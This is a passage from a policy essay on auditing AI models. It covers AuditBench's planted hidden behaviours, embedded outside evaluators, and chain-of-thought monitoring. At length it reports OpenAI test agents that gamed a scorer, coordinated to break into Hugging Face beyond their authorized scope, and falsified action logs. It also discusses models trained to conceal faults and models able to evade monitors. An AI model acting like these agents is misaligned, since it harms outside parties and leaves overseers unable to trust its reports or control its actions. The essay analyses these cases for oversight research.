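White-box tools did best on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat and 86.6% for assisted text continuation. With the same concealment training, white-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. After the stricter concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 points on models that had learned from demonstrations.

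### A clue the investigator could not use

White-box tools helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation, and the investigator found this through ordinary chat in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight runs. The investigator found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 each with assisted prefilling and assisted text continuation, which need no access to internals.

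No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the users in them said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

The investigator sometimes had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Steering the models towards honesty hindered the investigator, because the steered models reported faults they did not have and the investigator pursued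 them.

Some of the weakness of white-box tools may therefore come from how the investigator used them, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might need less help using its tools. The investigator's use of black-box tools may have limited their results too, since it never tried unassisted text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

*Pando* (2026) points out that an auditor with a white-box tool may do better only because the tool elicits more information from the model, when better questions would have done the same. To control for this, *Pando* gives auditors with and without the tool the same questions, answers and number of attempts, using models that had learned decision rules of one to four steps. When the models explained their rules faithfully, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. But an auditor looking for a concealed fault can't count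 on a faithful explanation.

### Planted faults and natural ones

It is unclear how far these results apply to faults that arise on their own, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses the same kind of test to compare interpretability tools. The paper also warns that results can vary a good deal with how researchers trained the model.

Planted faults may be easier to find because training on one narrow habit changes a small part of the model, and that part can be quite easy to interpret. A fault that develops over months of general training could be spread much more widely. The AuditBench investigator also knew that there was a planted behaviour to find. All 56 models had one, so the study could not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model without one. The investigator made ten guesses per run, and a run could count as successful even if nine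 of them were wrong.

Planted faults may be harder to find because researchers train the model to hide them, whereas a natural fault such as flattery may be easy to see.

The choice of planted faults also affects how black-box and white-box tools compare. Text continuation did well partly because many of the models had learned their behaviour from documents, and a model trained on thousands of reports of its own misconduct will tend to write another. Text continuation helped much less with models trained on demonstrations. The models also seemed able to describe their behaviour, since they confessed to it before they were trained not to. A model may be unable to describe a fault that arises naturally. In that case, an auditor couldn't draw out a confession, and reading activations might be more useful than AuditBench suggests.

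### What remains of the case against black-box audits

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access, as well as information about how the developer built and tested the model. AuditBench has weakened the case for white-box access, because with the tools available in early 2026, examining a model's internals was less useful on average than questioning it well.

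The word "insufficient" has held up better. On models that learned from demonstrations and had the stricter concealment training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed 92% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.222)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

Audit runs are not independent, because some behaviours are easy to find and others are nearly invisible. In the four models where the behaviour was strong concern for animal welfare, audits through ordinary chat found it in 60 of 64 runs. Repeating the audit would mostly find the easy behaviours again, and an official would have a hundred guesses to check.

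AuditBench also did not test the effect of giving the investigator information about the model's development, which Casper and colleagues also wanted. The investigator never saw the training data. Anyone who read a few dozen of the 3,000 demonstrations would probably have spotted the behaviour without any special tool. A fault that nobody trained in deliberately would have no such set of demonstrations, but a record of which answers training rewarded could still point to its cause.

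The study comes partly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how much access outsiders need. That is one reason to repeat it. Another is that the main results all come from one base model, so the study should also be repeated on others. Sheshadri and colleagues have made this possible by releasing the models, the training data and the investigator.

### Evidence that someone else could check

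Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model has a feature for deception, which stayed inactive throughout testing. The regulator can't make much use of this claim until she knows how the developer found the feature and how often it fails. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop common rules for auditing such claims, and they list several mistakes she could ask about.

The feature may miss some deceptions. When a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features, a more specific feature can take over some of the cases that a general one should cover, and the general one then doesn't activate on them. The developer should therefore report how many known deceptions the feature detects. If it detects 60 out of 100, a lack of activation is weak evidence of honesty.

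The method might also produce a convincing feature where there is nothing to find. Lan and colleagues recommend running it on a model with random weights or on data with scrambled labels, where it ought to fail. They cite *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025). If a tool finds nameable features in a network that has learned nothing, being able to name a feature is not enough to show that the network learned it.

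Next, the regulator should ask whether steering the feature changes the model's behaviour. When researchers claim to have found a whole circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour, Lan and colleagues add a test of whether each component is necessary. Let *D(C)* measure how far the behaviour of the circuit *C* differs from that of the full model. For every component *k* in the circuit, removing it should make the match worse:

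D(C without k) > D(C)

A circuit that passes this test may not be the only one that fits. Lan and colleagues cite work suggesting that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. Two honest teams could therefore give a court different accounts of the same model, each supported by good experiments.

Finally, the developer may have shown only its best examples. Researchers can guard against this by testing random samples and reporting the failures. The AuditBench model that was sceptical of regulation is a highlighted case, chosen from 672 pairings of a tool with a model. With that many pairings, some would show large gains by luck. Sheshadri and colleagues also report the results for every pairing, so readers can see how unusual the case is.

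Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on, and warn readers if any of these turned out to be wrong. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information they must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

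They also warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. Regulators might be tempted to do so because they find checklists the easiest form of evidence to use. The platform has no community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive tests could become too expensive on frontier models.

The false-alarm rate is the most useful missing figure for a decision about a particular model. A future AuditBench could measure it by including models with no planted behaviour and letting the investigator answer "nothing found". A second team with different tools could then audit the same models without seeing the first team's report.

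### A desk inside the company

Auditors, meanwhile, asked for access to the companies themselves. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers take in outside evaluators. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

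The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of auditing groups, replied on September 18 with a letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the group demanded in the letter that evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as an internal assessor. It also wanted evaluators to be able to reach the company's board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities.

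On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On October 15, it announced that it had started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot involving four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions that one of the four, Apollo Research, accepted.

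| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public | In Apollo's case, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
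| Evaluators | Only METR has this level of access | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |

Anthropic's terms come fairly close to the letter's demands on access and publication, but OpenAI's do not. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees but considers all four organisations good choices. METR will be able to set its own priorities within its assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

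The rule about conversations could be the most restrictive condition on Apollo. Apollo can't publish information from talks with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

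Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

### Redactions, money and access to internals

Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In an assessment published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish,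 a co-founder of Anthropic, said this review was separate from the new programme of evaluators.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for Anthropic, and list what kinds of evidence were missing. That is much better than a veto, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where other experts might disagree. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

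Officials could narrow this gap by reading the unredacted version. The European Commission could probably demand it, and starting in 2028, an auditor under the Illinois law will be able to see unredacted documents.

Funding also raises doubts about evaluators' independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's criteria include that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR takes donations rather than fees, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

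Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead compares it to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison only partly fits, because bank examiners work for the state and the bank does not choose them.

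Testing a model from inside the company may even change its answers. Researchers at Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models were more cautious with users who appeared to be AI company employees. An evaluator with an employee's account should therefore repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

Neither company's arrangement guarantees that an outsider will read the model's activations and report on them independently. METR may not see the architecture of Anthropic's models. It could presumably still use Anthropic's interpretability tools, but would find it hard to build its own. At OpenAI, the interpretability company Goodfire will handle the work on internals, helping to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for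 this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Goodfire could make the work more useful to outsiders by publishing how often its tools raised an alarm, how many alarms were false, and which known problems the tools missed. Publishing this would reveal very little about how OpenAI builds its models.

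## Reading agents' written reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

Besides their activations, many models produce a chain of thought, which is written in ordinary words. A developer can save this text along with the commands the model runs, and outside investigators and officials can, in principle, read it too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their chains of thought became the main evidence of what they had been trying to do.

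### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string (the flag) as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

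Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of them have never been solved by any model in its tests. These make up 22% of the collection, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised on July 8 and used to share ways of cheating. The agents got onto the internet, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and the next day connected it with the attack.

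Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. Together, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Thirty years of reading

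Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

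Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, Sol suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

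They had better evidence that the record was nearly complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimate that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It allowed the published report to include 30 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought, while the private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Still,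 an official who has only the published report can read only a tiny selection of the agents' reasoning.

### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a general way to produce flags without solving the tasks. They kept going because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

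Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Sol read their chains of thought and recorded every reason it found for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
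| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that about 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 mainly by solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

OpenAI's own report gives a simpler motive, that the models wanted to find the solutions online. The table is partly consistent with that, but the two accounts call for different fixes. Keeping solutions off the internet would help with agents that are looking for answers, but would do little about agents that can already produce the flag and are worried about how they got it.

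Some agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for such admissions, but found them often. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously. Fortune added that the models may not even have considered their work cheating, but the chains of thought make that hard to believe.

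The agents reasoned a lot about getting past automated checks but very little about deceiving people. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to. The difference between evading checks and deceiving people could matter legally, because deceiving the developer is one of the things that can make an incident reportable in California, New York and Illinois. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on July 23, would require reports of models that hide their actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill exempts events during structured testing, and this attack began in a test.

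### A working memory with gaps

A model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The text is therefore a kind of memory. Changing it can change what the model does, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found when they edited one model's remarks about tests. By contrast, an explanation written after a loan is refused has no effect on the refusal.

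But the text omits the computation behind each token. Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Austin from Dallas without writing "Texas", and the readings from Opus 5's activations mentioned a lenient grader that its written reasoning did not. A chain of thought is a bit like a student's rough working in an exam, which the student uses but which leaves out some steps.

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful to the process behind the output by changing something in the prompt and looking for a trace of the change in the reasoning. Suppose they add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the model switches to that answer on 40 questions. If its reasoning mentions the hint on only 10 of them, the text leaves out a real cause three times out of four. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of research on agents, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite two studies that found faithfulness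 to be variable and sometimes poor. They add that poor faithfulness makes the text an unreliable audit record but does not prove any intention to deceive.

Monitorability is a less demanding standard, and usually more useful to an official. A chain of thought is monitorable if someone who reads it can predict or detect the behaviour that matters. An agent might misdescribe how it did a calculation and still write plainly that it is about to use a stolen password.

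### Measurements before and after GPT-6 Astra

The evidence from 2025 was fairly encouraging. METR (2025) used simple monitoring of chains of thought to detect and catalogue models' cheating in its own tests, and concluded that the models knew users would not want them to cheat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a paper that described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

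A model can hide a plan from a monitor only if it has some control over what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI measured this control in March 2026 with CoT-Control, an open-source collection of more than 13,000 tasks. The tasks gave 13 reasoning models simple instructions about their chains of thought, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. Bishop (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that the models mostly failed. This was indirect evidence that models would struggle to hide a plan, since leaving out an incriminating sentence may be easier than writing everything in lower case.

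Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on a measure of this kind of control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise makes monitoring less dependable, because a model with more control over its reasoning text can more easily keep things out of it, though Forkast calls it an improvement.

OpenAI also tested monitorability directly, by measuring how much a model's chain of thought reveals about its misbehavior. In some tests OpenAI left the model's incentives unchanged, and in others it tried to make the model evade the monitor. The model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths.

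OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly means when someone instructs them to. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, because a long plan is hard to carry out without writing some of it down.

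OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked out-of-scope software more often than Sol did. The two organisations used different tests, so both results may be right. But if OpenAI relied on written reasoning to spot violations, a less monitorable model would appear to commit fewer violations than it did.

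Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes each token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until models reasoned without any readable text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A standard would help regulators, who now have each developer's own tests but no common scale. CoT-Control is public and could form part of one, although developers could also train their models on it.

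### What happens if officials grade the reasoning

If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the reasoning can become a worse guide to what the model does. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI therefore tries to avoid training on chains of thought by keeping them from the automated graders that decide what to reward. The investigators suspect this helps explain why the agents took so little care over their reasoning. Many planned to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their thoughts. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

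A regulator could destroy this advantage by accident. Suppose a law let a company release an agent only if a monitor flagged fewer than 1% of its chains of thought. The company could meet the target by making the agent behave better, or by training it until the flagged phrases disappeared. The second method would probably be quicker, and the official figures would look the same either way. It would be safer to make developers keep the reasoning and show it to investigators, and to base penalties on what the agent did.

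OpenAI's own plans raise a similar problem. Since the attack, it has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. Staff put pressure on the model's written reasoning if they penalise the model for what the monitor flagged, but not if they respond to an alert by repairing an impossible task.

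### Alerts that people had already seen

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI revised the monitor after it knew what to look for. The claim would be more convincing with results from other incidents and the number of false alarms.

The company had also received warnings without this monitor. On May 26, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using such a board during an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service and shut it down. The tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging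 Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

Reading more text would not have corrected the decision of June 27, because the staff already knew about the board. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this problem more directly, since the teams it pages are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### Logs of actions as evidence

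Syed and colleagues expect companies that run agents to prove compliance mainly by reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes. They think a chain of thought will count for less, because European rules on explanation and oversight mostly concern systems and decisions. Their prediction fits the American lending rules, which do not require a bank to describe a loan officer's thought process.

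A log of actions is enough for many official purposes. It can show which agent used a stolen credential, when, and what it downloaded, which would establish unauthorised access whatever the agent was thinking. Someone outside the developer may also have a matching record. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts support that date.

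The agents had nevertheless tampered with some of the logs. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, where the record showed one command but the computer had run another or returned a made-up result. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, though they could have missed subtler ones. The chains of thought helped because agents wrote openly about what they were testing. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps logs separate from the transcripts it gave the investigators. A regulator would need to know which set is authoritative and whether an agent can write to it.

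Approvals need similar care. One agent thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A log with a column for approvals could show a request, a review and a decision even though no person was involved. Syed and colleagues want a standard format for agents' action logs, and that format should record whether each approval came from a human.

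Neither kind of record was enough to show where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from training and found that the models had sometimes been rewarded for cheating, and that they cheated more often as training went on. Outside investigators could not check this because their investigation did not cover training. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigations of serious incidents should cover both the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training produced them.

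Experiments could also have tested the motives that the investigators inferred from the text. For example, the investigators could have told the research model that no scorer would read its transcript and watched whether it still attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

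## Does a state need to see inside the model?

The published investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on what the agents wrote and did, not on readings of their activations. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether a government should settle for that kind of evidence. Some think that nobody can safely govern a model without understanding its internals. Others would rely on tests and the power to block a release, or doubt that a full explanation is possible. Some also worry that officials who deal only with visible dangers will speed up the release of models with hidden ones.

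### Asking a suspect whether he is guilty

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei compares testing a model for deception to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but a terrorist has reason to lie, and a deceptive model would likewise give good answers in a test. Amodei therefore wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, which would probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and the weaknesses that let users trick it into breaking its rules. A developer could scan the model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

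In April 2025, Amodei thought there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could catch models "red-handed" while they were thinking deceitful thoughts. Fifteen months later, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack more or less did so by reading transcripts, which is evidence against the idea that only a scan could reveal such thoughts. But GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessors' did, and if that trend continues, evidence from activations will matter more.

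Amodei also claims that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to using AI for mortgage decisions, because the law requires lenders to explain those decisions. This overstates the obstacle, because a lender can usually find the reasons it must give by changing details in the application and running the model again. This would be harder with a language model that reads an applicant's letter, since the lender might not have a fixed list of factors to vary.

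In the essay, Amodei thinks it makes no sense yet to require companies to scan their models, since "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". If a law simply told developers to scan for deception, a company could comply with a tool that missed nearly everything, and an official could not prove a violation without a standard for how good the tool had to be. Amodei proposed that companies instead disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic later supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, none of which mentions interpretability.

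He also describes a race between interpretability and AI capability. In 2025, he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If a state needed reliable interpretability before it could govern models, it probably could not have governed those of 2026.

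### What an insurer would do with a circuit

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) describe in more detail who would use such evidence. They write for Lexsi Labs, an AI company, and focus mainly on private oversight by auditors, certifiers, insurers and large buyers. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable components and "audit hooks" that keep an unalterable record of the internal steps behind each decision.

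An auditor could then trace an output to the components that produced it. A certifier could run the same interventions on every new version to check that its safety mechanisms worked as before. An insurer could study how easily those mechanisms failed, and a buyer could require traceability in the contract.

Insurers can price car insurance without examining drivers' brains because they have records of millions of accidents. They have hardly any record for a new AI model, and each new version makes the existing record less relevant. Suppose an accident would cost $100 million, and an insurer can only put its yearly probability between 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $1 million a year. Evidence from inside the model would be worth paying for if it narrowed that range. So would better black-box tests, since black-box tests did more than evidence from inside the model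 to expose planted faults in the AuditBench experiment.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Designing a model for inspection may make it somewhat less capable. Mechanistic methods need a great deal of expert labour and do not yet scale to frontier models, and several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model's internals fails under scrutiny but leaves auditors falsely confident. An insurer has more reason to check such a story than a certifier paid by the developer, because an insurer that believed it would eventually lose money.

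### The examiner who cannot be rerun

Officials are opaque too, and the law professor Nicholas Caputo builds an argument on this in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), which is about American agencies that use AI in their own work. In an inventory for 2025, agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that the world can understand the state. He describes this as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility, which is about how well the state understands the world.

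His example is an examiner who denies a disability claim. She writes down her reasons, but psychologists have found that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgement. The file therefore records her own account, which nobody can check against what happened in her head. Courts have responded by demanding more records, reasons and replies to objections. As a result, a recent change to a single number in the national limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, with 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

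A neural network's reasoning is hard to follow too, but Caputo points out that researchers can examine its internals in ways they cannot examine a brain. If interpretability matures, an expert might be able to tell a court whether a model had really considered an alternative proposed in a public comment, or whether its stated reasons were a pretext. Courts could then check the substance of a decision and rely less on paperwork.

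The American lending rules fit his account of people, since they also accept stated reasons. His hopes for models are less well supported. A pattern of activations might show that the model represented the proposed alternative while it worked, but the model could do that without giving the alternative fair weight. Researchers would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the decision changed, and even a change would show only that the alternative had some influence.

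Much of a model's advantage over the examiner does not depend on interpretability. An agency can run the same claim through the model a thousand times, changing only the claimant's age, and compare the results. It cannot do this with the examiner, who would remember the file. Caputo wants overseers to test a model's stated reasons similarly, by checking them against its behaviour in comparable cases.

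He calls the interpretability part of his argument speculative, and his main proposals do not depend on it. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. They would follow new procedures when an update to a model effectively changed the rule it applied. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard.

Caputo also acknowledges that his plan will fail unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems overseen. If auditing a model ten times as complex costs ten times as much, the dossier only adds paperwork. Black-box tests do fairly well by this standard, since an agency can reuse a set of questions on a larger model. Interpretability does worse for now, because researchers have to refit many of their tools for each model.

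### Certifying models like aircraft

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their weights and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

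Amodei attributes the change to a better understanding of the risks. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created useless duties and missed the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills ended that uncertainty. He would limit the government's power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has an interest in such protections, since the government shut down Claude Fable 5 that same month.

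He doesn't list interpretability among the measures, although a tester could presumably use it. A state could therefore start regulating without the scan he had called for fourteen months earlier. Britain's tests support this approach for cyberattacks. When a model takes over a simulated network, officials learn that it can, and they don't need to know which activations were involved.

Loss of control is different, because a tester has to predict what a model will do when nobody is watching. A wing bends the same amount whether or not an inspector is on board, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and AISI could not rule this out for Claude Opus 5. Engineers also have a theory that lets them calculate the load on a wing in a storm that no test pilot has flown through. People who test a language model have a sample of its behaviour and no comparable theory for predicting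 the rest. The comparison with aviation assumes that a good test result will hold outside the test, which is what a regulator most needs to establish for loss of control.

The power to block a model's release does not cover the developer's own use of it before release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so blocking its release would not have stopped them. A developer can give an AI model work to do, or an attack to simulate, months before any customer sees it, whereas an aircraft can do little harm before it leaves the hangar. The tests would have to come before the developer's internal use, and officials would need a way to find out when that use had begun.

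### Processes without a shortcut

Dean Ball, the former White House AI staffer who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks it is a mistake to demand a rational explanation of neural networks. He was responding to a Senate roadmap on AI policy, which suggested that the opacity of some AI systems "may be unacceptable" where American law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works.

Ball replies that a neural network is an emergent order, like a market or a species, which arises without anyone designing it. Training keeps small changes to the weights that improve the model's predictions, whether or not people could follow the result. The model also has far fewer weights than there are facts in its training data, so it has to compress what it learns by storing many things in the same weights. Ball regards this compression as the model's intelligence, because a model large enough to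 store each fact separately would just be a copy of the data.

He then borrows an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 seems to take 999 steps, but there is a shortcut:

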